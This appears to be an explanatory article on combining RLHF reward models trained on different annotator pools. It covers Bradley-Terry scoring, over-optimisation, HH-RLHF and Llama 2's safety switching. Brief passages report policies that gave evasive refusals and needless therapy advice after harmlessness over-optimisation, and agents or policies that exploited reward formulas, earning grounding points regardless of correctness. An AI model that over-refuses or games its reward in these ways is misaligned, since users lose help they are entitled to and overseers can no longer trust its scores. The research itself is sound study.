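# Combining reward models trained on different annotators and prompt distributions

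## What a reward model learns and why several are combined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score that stands in for human judgement of the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a set of methods for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. People cannot judge every response that a language model writes during training, so they judge a sample, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Its scores then guide the training of the language model, called the policy.

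Developers often train several reward models. One may learn from people who judged how helpful responses were, and another from people who judged how harmful they were. Each group of people, together with its instructions, is an annotator pool, and each pool usually works on its own prompt distribution, or mix of prompt types. Training the policy requires a single score per response, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores from these component reward models. Whether a rule makes sense depends on what the scores mean, which depends on how the models learned to assign them.

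### From comparisons to scores

Annotators seldom write down scores. They usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Getting from such choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, at

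$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores imply an even split. A 1-point lead implies that annotators choose the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time, and a 3-point lead implies 95 percent.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. The developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number. Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, this means minimising

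$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13, so the loss is largest when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

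The word "differences" matters a good deal for anyone who wants to combine scores. Take any function $C(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y_c) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

$$\text{so } L \text{ is unchanged, whatever } C(x) \text{ is.}$$

A reward model that scores all answers about tax near 10 and all answers about cooking near −5 can therefore fit the comparisons just as well as one that centres both topics on zero. A score of 3.1 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that, as a result, any non-linear transformation of a score depends on the arbitrary $C(x)$ unless the developer first subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

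Although the loss leaves $C(x)$ free, in a trained network these offsets carry some information about which prompts tend to get good responses, probably inherited from the underlying language model. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six open reward models to pick the top 30 percent of a pool of responses to many different prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the prompt's average score on a separate set of reference responses. The subtraction preserves the ranking within every prompt, but the average human helpfulness rating of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop came from a model trained on pairwise preferences. A developer cannot rely on this information, though. In a controlled comparison on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training on each prompt's average rating produced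 a selected set rated 0.18 points higher than Bradley-Terry training did.

### From scores to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so $C(x)$ has no effect on which one wins. The size of the gaps between scores has no effect either, because selection depends only on their order.

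Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. With no restraint the policy can drift a long way from the text it started out producing, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

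The policy in training is $\pi$, the starting policy is $\pi_0$, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the one have moved from those of the other. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

Reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. $C(x)$ again has no effect, because it scales this factor equally for every response to the prompt, but the size of the gaps between scores matters. Doubling all the scores of a single reward model doesn't change which responses best-of-n selects, but it doubles the exponent in reinforcement learning. When the scores of two reward models are summed, doubling one model's scores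 can also change which response best-of-n selects.

Either method can be taken too far. A reward model is an approximation, and a search for high scores finds the places where it is wrong along with the responses that are good. Over-optimisation is the regime in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of it. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, they trained smaller reward models on those labels, and they tracked the large model's verdict while optimising against the small ones. For best-of-n selection, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed

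$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Best-of-n moves the policy by a KL divergence of only $\log n - (n-1)/n$. That comes to 1.8 for 16 candidates and about 10 for 60,000, so it is a fairly gentle optimiser. Reinforcement learning covered far more distance for the same gain. In this set-up the KL penalty did not improve the quality attainable at a given distance. Its effect resembled stopping the training early.

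How hard a developer can safely push depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is the spread of true quality among responses, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The parameter $p$ is a rough measure of how well comparisons made on one prompt help with another. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, matched the predicted dependence on $M$ closely.

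If the result carries over to human labels, doubling the data would add only about 0.7 to the KL divergence that the data can support, so volume is a weak argument for either merging datasets or keeping them apart. Relevance would matter in the same way as volume, because only the product $pM$ enters the bound. A component reward model whose comparisons have little relevance to the current prompt would therefore be roughly equivalent to one trained on very little data.

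### Two annotator pools and two kinds of prompt

The best-known example of separately collected judgements is HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected it. Paid workers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn they chose between two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic ran two versions of this task.

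| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| What workers wrote | Requests for help with any text-based task: questions, editing, plans, advice | Attempts to provoke harmful replies, such as help with a bank robbery or toxic language |
| Which reply they chose | The more helpful and honest one | The more harmful one |
| Where conversations drifted | Towards better replies | Towards worse replies |
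| Comparisons, initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Comparisons, later models | 74,000 | 2,000 |

To train for harmlessness, a developer reverses the second column's choices and treats the reply that the worker passed over as the preferred one.

The two pools partly overlapped. About 30 selected workers, half from the freelance platform Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, regularly received priority tasks. A larger group from Mechanical Turk mainly did the adversarial task, known as red-teaming. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It did not screen them for agreement, and when its researchers later judged a sample, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

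When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on one dataset and tested it on the other, its accuracy was significantly worse than chance. This is the strongest evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are different standards. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50 percent, and scoring well below that requires systematically preferring the replies annotators rejected. On red-teaming prompts, the helpfulness model tends to prefer the reply that complies, and on ordinary requests, the harmlessness model tends to prefer the reply that does less.

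A developer can still train one model on all the data, as Anthropic mostly did, but this fixes the balance between the two aims during training. With separate models, the developer can change the balance afterwards, retrain one model when new data arrives, and see which model lowered a response's score. Wang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each half of the Anthropic data for this kind of experiment, and Meta built separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2.

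Anthropic's harmlessness data has a gap that matters when combining reward models. Workers always steered the conversation towards the worse reply, so beyond the first turn the data contains few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on red-teaming prompts. Some of their earlier policies gave similarly evasive replies, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They scored one such policy separately on the two kinds of prompt. Its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of those in the training comparisons, while its helpfulness scores were well within the normal range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

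### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of old medicine, and the policy produces three candidate responses. The detailed answer explains which drugs to return, which to flush and how to make the rest unusable before binning them. The brief answer says to take everything to a pharmacy. The third is a refusal. The scores below are invented. The last three columns add the two scores after multiplying the harmlessness score by a weight.

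| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.6 | Total, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 2.0 | −1.0 | **1.50** | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Brief answer | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.45 | **1.50** | 1.70 |
| Refusal | −1.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | **3.00** |

The winner depends on the weight. The detailed answer wins when the weight is below about 0.53, the brief answer wins between about 0.53 and 0.63, and the refusal wins above that. The developer can't determine which weight to use from either set of comparisons, because no annotator traded off one score against the other.

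One possible problem is off-distribution scoring, in which a reward model scores input unlike its training data. The harmlessness model learned from conversations in which people were trying to extract something bad, and a refusal was usually the least harmful reply. The 4.0 may be a score that suits a request for poison, misapplied to someone who mentions drugs because they are clearing out a bathroom cabinet. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes such errors to very limited feedback and a flexible network, which together produce inaccurate scores on inputs the training data did not cover. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether it rests on thousands of similar comparisons or none.

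The scores can also hide disagreement. On helpfulness, the detailed answer leads the brief one by 0.8, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that annotators choose it 69 percent of the time. This could be because every annotator finds the choice close and leans towards detail, or because 69 percent always want detail and 31 percent always want brevity. Both pools produce the same gap, but in the second, almost a third of the people would always get the answer they like less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions made here, including that a single number determines preferences and that it doesn't matter which annotator is judging, and adds that real data often violates them. Hidden context is anything that influences an annotator but isn't available to the reward model, such as having small children at home. The problem grows when the policy's users are not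 the people who judged the training data, a mismatch that Chaudhari and colleagues also note.

On harmlessness the refusal leads the brief answer by 3.5 points, and on helpfulness it trails by 2.2, so adding the scores at equal weight favors the refusal. These gaps imply that 97 percent of harmlessness annotators would pick the refusal as safer and 90 percent of helpfulness annotators would pick the brief answer as more useful. They measure how reliably people agree on a direction, not how much is at stake. The harmlessness gap might be large only because nearly everyone agrees that refusing is slightly safer. The two scores may also be in different units, because annotator pools differ in consistency and reward models differ in how they were trained. The problem is the relative size of the gaps, which the free offset $C(x)$ does not affect. Adding 10 to all three harmlessness scores, for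 example, changes no winner in the table.

Developers have tried four broad approaches. They can pool all the comparisons and train one reward model, keep the components separate and merge their scores by a fixed formula such as the weighted sum above, treat the components as an ensemble and lower the score wherever they disagree, or choose one component for each prompt and ignore the rest. These approaches can give opposite results on the medicine question. If the harmlessness model gives the detailed answer a low score only because the question is unlike its training data, it is right to ignore that model, and lowering the score for disagreement may penalize a good answer. But if the low score is justified, the developer should not ignore it. The choice therefore depends on whether reward models transfer to prompts and people they were not trained on, whether different models' scores are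 comparable, whether disagreement among annotators reflects error or a real difference in values, and whether a developer can detect that a reward model is scoring unfamiliar input.

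## Pooling all comparisons to train one reward model

The simplest approach is to put every pool's comparisons into one training set, ignore who made them, and train a single reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model then learns from more data than it would from any one pool. Its scores are all on one scale, so the developer doesn't have to reconcile units or choose a rule for combining scores. Much of what makes a response good, such as answering the question and getting the facts right, matters in every dataset, so the model can learn it from one and apply it to another. Pooling also takes less compute and storage. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* that training and storing several reward models is a heavy burden when each is the size of a language model.

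Pooling still leaves a trade-off between datasets. In the question about old medicine, a pooled model has to rank the detailed answer, the brief answer and the refusal. Zeng and colleagues note that plain mixing weights each dataset by its share of the comparisons. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore depends partly on how much of each kind of data the developer happened to collect.

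### How a large mixture is built

By 2025, many open reward models were trained on much the same data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. They responded by gathering 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

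The first stage of their selection covered about 1 million comparisons. For each comparison, a language model described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what the user wanted, then wrote a guideline for judging it. Human annotators checked a small share, using search engines for factual claims and running code where correctness depended on it. Other language models labelled many more, with similar human-judged examples included in their instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled comparisons, tested it on the human-labelled ones, and retrieved up to eight new comparisons similar to each one it got wrong. They repeated this cycle eight times.

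The second stage was automatic. A comparison stayed in if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label, and language models judged the rest again. A further check added about 5 million comparisons whose labels agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-verified comparisons and at least one of the other judges.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the result with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. The amount of data does not explain the gain, because in tests on an early version of the mixture, about 290,000 curated comparisons were enough to beat the previous best, while 12 million additional uncurated ones failed to improve on the starting model. The quality of the human judgements also mattered a great deal. In a test of a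 single round, the average score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when they also had the guidelines and search tools.

This procedure treats a label that conflicts with the human-verified data as a mistake, and often it probably is. When Liu and colleagues trained an experimental model that also included discarded comparisons with their labels reversed, its average score rose to 88.6. The mixture has one scale partly because they first removed much of the disagreement. But the procedure would treat annotators with a consistent minority taste the same way as careless ones, and benchmarks that mostly mark one response as correct are poorly suited to detecting the loss of that taste.

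### Pooled training as a vote

The main objection to pooling concerns what the score means when annotators apply different standards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity, or the standard the annotator applied, as hidden context. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. For a response $a$ in a set $A$,

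$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who would choose $a$ over $b$, and ties count as half. The Borda count is the average share of the vote that a response wins against the others.

The proof rests on a condition that holds wherever the loss is at its minimum. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, every response $a$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{c\in A} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c\in A} p(a,c)$$

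The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The left side rises with $r(a)$ in the same way for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a model that can give each response any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so responses with more wins tend to get higher scores but don't always.

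The paper illustrates the problem with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Some of its responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of the users who give feedback have high incomes, and that high- and low-income users value the responses as follows (the values are invented).

| Response | Value to high-income users (80%) | Value to low-income users (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
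|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | **2.0** | 0.35 |
| Gives other advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | **0.65** |

Mentioning the grant is worth two and a half times as much on average as the other advice, but it loses 80 percent of the comparisons. Bradley-Terry training therefore scores the other advice $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 points, higher. The gap would be the same if the grant were worth 1,000 to each low-income student, because each student's choice counts equally regardless of how much the student stands to gain.

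Borda count can also overrule a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses:

| Response | Value to annotators | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60%, 0 to the other 40% | **6.0** | 0.57 |
| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to the other 10% (who all get 0 from A) | 2.8 | **0.60** |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response A has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Borda count still ranks B first, because B beats C by 90 to 10. Without C, A would come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses were compared, which in practice depends on which language models the developer sampled from. Borda count also rewards insincere voting, because annotators who want A to win can help it by claiming to prefer C to B.

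A developer could apply a different voting rule to the same data. Copeland's rule, for example, counts how many rivals a response beats by a majority, and it would choose A here. But it would still rank the grant last in the college example, as would any rule that follows the majority when there are only two options.

A second theorem shows that a different voting rule would not solve the problem, because no deterministic algorithm that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two responses, the first of which is worth 0 to everyone. The second is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. If those values are instead 1 and −3, the average is −1. In both cases exactly half the population chooses the second response, so the data are identical. The algorithm must therefore give the same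 ranking in both cases, and that ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

This result is a weaker argument against pooling than it may seem, because training separate reward models on high-income and low-income students would only partly solve the problem. The separate models would show that the groups disagree, but not that one group has ten times as much at stake. That information has to come from outside the comparisons. With separate models, though, the developer can use it by weighting the smaller group's score. Average utility is also a debatable goal, and the paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

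They also prove that pooled training does rank responses by average utility if disagreement is random noise that affects every response in the same way. The objection is therefore stronger when annotators disagree because they want different things than when they disagree by mistake.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of comparison and on both together. They then used the resulting models to score 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

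| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model is safe but no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The pooled model recovers most of the helpfulness accuracy, but it scores the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs, because the helpfulness comparisons favor compliance.

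The experiment used a modified version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The two kinds of prompt in the original data differ so much that models trained on the pooled labels learned to score each response by the standard that applied to its prompt. To hide the standard, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. The 25.1 percent therefore measures the effect of pooling when the prompt gives little indication of which standard was used.

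Bai and colleagues had already found that pooling the two original sets works fairly well. A model trained on the mixture learned to favour helpful responses to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. When the prompts in each pool differ this clearly, a pooled model can learn which standard to apply. Prompts that could have come from either pool, such as the medicine question, are harder.

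### Predicting a spread of scores

A developer can keep the pooled data and change what the model predicts. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training minimises

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

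whenever an annotator chooses $a$ over $b$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ pulls the predicted choice towards 50:50, so the model can use it for responses that some annotators like and others reject. A second, categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

The developer can then rank responses by a low quantile, a score the response rarely falls below. The researchers used the 1 percent quantile, which for a normal distribution is $\mu - 2.33s$. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its 1 percent quantile is −1.33 and the refusal's is −0.20, so the refusal ranks higher.

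With this rule, the categorical version scored the harmful response higher in 13.4 percent of the 187 pairs and the mean-and-standard-deviation version did so in 20.3 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for the ordinary pooled model. The categorical version's helpfulness accuracy was 66.2 percent, 2 points lower than the ordinary model's. When the researchers ranked responses without the low quantile, both versions favored the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did, at 32.1 and 30.5 percent, so the benefit came from the cautious ranking rule.

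The predicted spreads also give a test for mixed objectives. The measure is

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The remainder comes from hidden context. For the mean-and-standard-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but 0.53 indicates mixed data in one and pure harmlessness data in the other. A developer would have to compare datasets using the same version, since no fixed threshold separates mixed from unmixed data.

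The method is still subject to the impossibility theorem, because two populations that produce the same comparisons will also produce the same predicted spreads. A low quantile also does not help the low-income students, because the grant's value to them lies at the upper end of the distribution, which the rule ignores. The spread differs from epistemic uncertainty in that more data would not remove it. The method is still useful as a guard against responses that satisfy one standard by violating another, and it does not require the developer to have recorded which standard each annotator applied.

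### Accuracy and calibration on mixed data

Zeng and colleagues compared pooled and separate training more broadly, on five datasets: the two halves of HH-RLHF, a set of open-ended assistant conversations, a set of answers researched on the web, and a set of summaries. They sampled about 40,000 comparisons from each and trained models of four sizes. In the table, "separate" means that the model trained on each dataset scored the matching test set.

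| Model size | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, pooled | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 65.5% | 62.4% | 3.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 2.8 billion | 66.1% | 64.0% | 3.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 7 billion | 69.3% | 70.1% | 3.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 13 billion | 71.5% | 70.9% | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |

Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a model implies and how often it is right. The researchers sorted test comparisons into ten bins by implied probability, measured the gap in each bin, and averaged the gaps.

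Pooling lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 3 points, but changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction for models with 7 billion parameters or more. The results also give some support to the claim about shared features. At 7 billion parameters, pooling raised accuracy on the web-research data, the smallest of the five sets, from 67 to 72 percent, but lowered accuracy on harmlessness from 75 to 73 percent.

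In Zeng and colleagues' figures, larger models suffer less from mixed preferences in accuracy but not in calibration, although the paper's conclusion doesn't make this distinction. The calibration gap between pooled and separate training was about 1.8 points for the smallest model and 2.9 for the largest. This matters for reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to the size of differences between scores.

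The most obvious alternative to pooling, averaging the raw scores of the five separate models, did much worse, with 58 percent accuracy at 7 billion parameters. However, it is a weak baseline, because some of the models were scoring text quite unlike their training data and the researchers did not try to put the scores in the same units.

They also tried to improve the calibration by reweighting the datasets in every training batch, to keep any one dataset from skewing the scores too much. This cut the pooled calibration error from 5.4 to 3.6 points for the smallest model, but only from 5.6 to 5.0 for the largest. They then used each reward model to pick the best of four responses, and fine-tuned a chatbot on the responses it picked. GPT-4, acting as judge, favoured the chatbot trained with the reweighted model in 44 or 45 percent of cases and the other in 32 to 34 percent, depending on the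 reward model's size. They attribute this to the better calibration. But picking the best of four depends only on the order of the scores, so the two reward models must also have ranked some responses differently, and that could account for the whole effect.

### How the question is asked

Datasets also differ in what they ask of annotators. Most show two responses, but some ask people to choose the best of several. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to a list $Y$ sets the probability of choosing $y$ at

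$$P(y \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'\in Y} e^{r(y')}}$$

This formula implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on the list. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that choices between texts violate this assumption, because a list can contain several nearly equivalent responses.

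Suppose 60 percent of people want detailed answers and 40 percent want short ones. If they choose between one of each, the detailed answer wins 60 percent of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.41 points higher. If they choose among two detailed answers and one short one, the people who want detail split evenly between the two detailed answers, so the three responses get 30, 30 and 40 percent of the choices. To match these shares, the model must score the short answer 0.29 points above each detailed one, which reverses the ranking even though nobody's preferences have changed.

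Xu and colleagues produced this reversal in a trained reward model. They used one factual question, which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. In one training set, the annotators chose between one answer from each model. In the other, they chose from one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. They picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time in both. The reward model trained on pairs almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher and correctly predicted about 70 percent of test choices. The one trained on sets of four tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy fell below 50 percent.

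The experiment covers a single question with simulated annotators. The failure does not arise when every query is a pair, but it is a real hazard when pooling datasets with different formats. The paper suggests that converting longer lists into pairs might help, but the most direct conversion would not have worked here. If the chosen response counts as beating each of the others, every choice of the short answer yields three wins over detailed answers, while every choice of a detailed answer yields only one win over the short one. With a 30:70 split, the short answer still comes out ahead, with 0.9 wins per query against 0.7. Full rankings would avoid the problem, because annotators who want detail would place all three detailed answers above the short one.

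### One network with several heads

A compromise between one pooled model and several separate ones is to train a shared network in which each dataset has its own output layer, or head. The shared network can learn what the datasets have in common, while the heads keep each dataset's standards separate.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, use this design to join two kinds of data. One head learns from ordinary comparisons. The other learns to predict numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. If $f$ is the output of the shared network, training minimises the sum of two losses:

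$$-\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top[f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)]\big) \;+\; \big\|w_M^\top f(x',y') - q\big\|^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, where $w_S$ denotes the weights of the comparison head. In the second term, $w_M$ denotes the weights of the attribute head and $q$ denotes the ratings a response received. The two terms can use different prompts and responses.

Training the two heads jointly improved both. In one set-up with a 7-billion-parameter model, the attribute head's RewardBench score rose from 66.0 when trained alone to 79.9. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the comparison head's score rose from 64.2 to 71.0. Joint training does use extra information, since ratings contain more information about a response than a single choice does.

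Zhang and colleagues also tested the reward models off-distribution by training them on one collection of data, optimising a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from another, and measuring true quality with a larger reward model trained on that second collection. When the reward model also had 2 billion parameters, the existing methods were unreliable. One that added a text-generation objective improved quality under reinforcement learning but lowered it under best-of-n selection as the number of candidates grew. One with separate heads for quality and length showed the opposite pattern. Averaging the scores of separately trained comparison and attribute models worked well under reinforcement learning, but under best-of-n selection it did worse than the comparison model alone, apparently because the attribute model was weak. The jointly trained model beat all of these in both tests, and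 its comparison head alone did about as well as the average of its two heads.

The case for joint training is weaker with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed no clear over-optimisation off-distribution at that size, so there was less for joint training to correct, although it still gave higher quality.

These results also come from data in which the two heads mostly agree. The theory behind the method assumes that attribute ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the overall preference score. That is reasonable for correctness and helpfulness, but not for the conflicting helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. A shared network could still have separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the developer would again need a rule for merging the two scores.

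## Separate reward models combined by a fixed formula

Developers who keep their reward models separate mainly want to control the balance between objectives, which they can then set explicitly instead of letting the data determine it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) add in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that a developer can retrain or replace one component without affecting the others.

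Keeping the objectives separate can also produce more consistent data. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank the same responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

It is harder to show that separate models are more accurate. Meta's paper on its chatbot, *Llama 2* (2023), argues that a single reward model has a harder task because it must distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better response. On Meta's helpfulness test, its helpfulness model was right 63.2 percent of the time and its safety model 56.2 percent. On the safety test, the safety model was only slightly better, at 64.5 percent to the helpfulness model's 62.8. These figures compare the two specialized models with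 each other, so they don't show how a single model trained on the combined data would have done.

### Weighted sums

The simplest formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

In best-of-n selection, only the ratios between the weights matter, but in reinforcement learning their overall size matters too.

A weighted sum trades off scores at the same rate for every response. If harmlessness has half the weight of helpfulness, a point of harmlessness always counts as much as half a point of helpfulness, whether it makes a dangerous response borderline or a harmless response slightly blander. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, object that good scores on other measures can offset a dangerously low one, and that the policy gets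 as much reward for improving a satisfactory score as for repairing an unacceptable one. The refusal's win at equal weights in the medicine example illustrates the problem.

A policy can exploit a fixed formula during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a tool-using agent on a sum of points for correct answers and separate points for grounding. The agent earned the grounding points whether or not its answer was correct. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a policy on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy reached very high harmlessness scores, and they think it then exploited the helpfulness model's errors more heavily to keep its helpfulness score high too.

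Good weights are also hard to find. Each reward model stops being a useful guide at a different point in training, so the best weights depend on how long training will run, as Moskovitz and colleagues note.

### Llama 2's switching rule

For Llama 2, Meta did not add the two scores. It used the safety score $R_s$ for some responses and the helpfulness score $R_h$ for the rest:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

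Both scores have passed through a sigmoid, so they lie between 0 and 1. The tag marks prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but this threshold caught only 55 percent of unsafe responses. The formula would use the safety score for the rest only if their prompts were tagged.

Meta then converted $R_c$ back to an unbounded score with the logit function, the inverse of the sigmoid. It then whitened the result, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The paper reports that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

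The answer to the medicine question would depend entirely on the tag. With the tag, only safety counts, so the refusal scores highest. Without it, all three responses clear the threshold (−1.73 before the sigmoid), so only helpfulness counts and the detailed answer scores highest. The brief answer is a reasonable compromise, but it does not score highest in either case.

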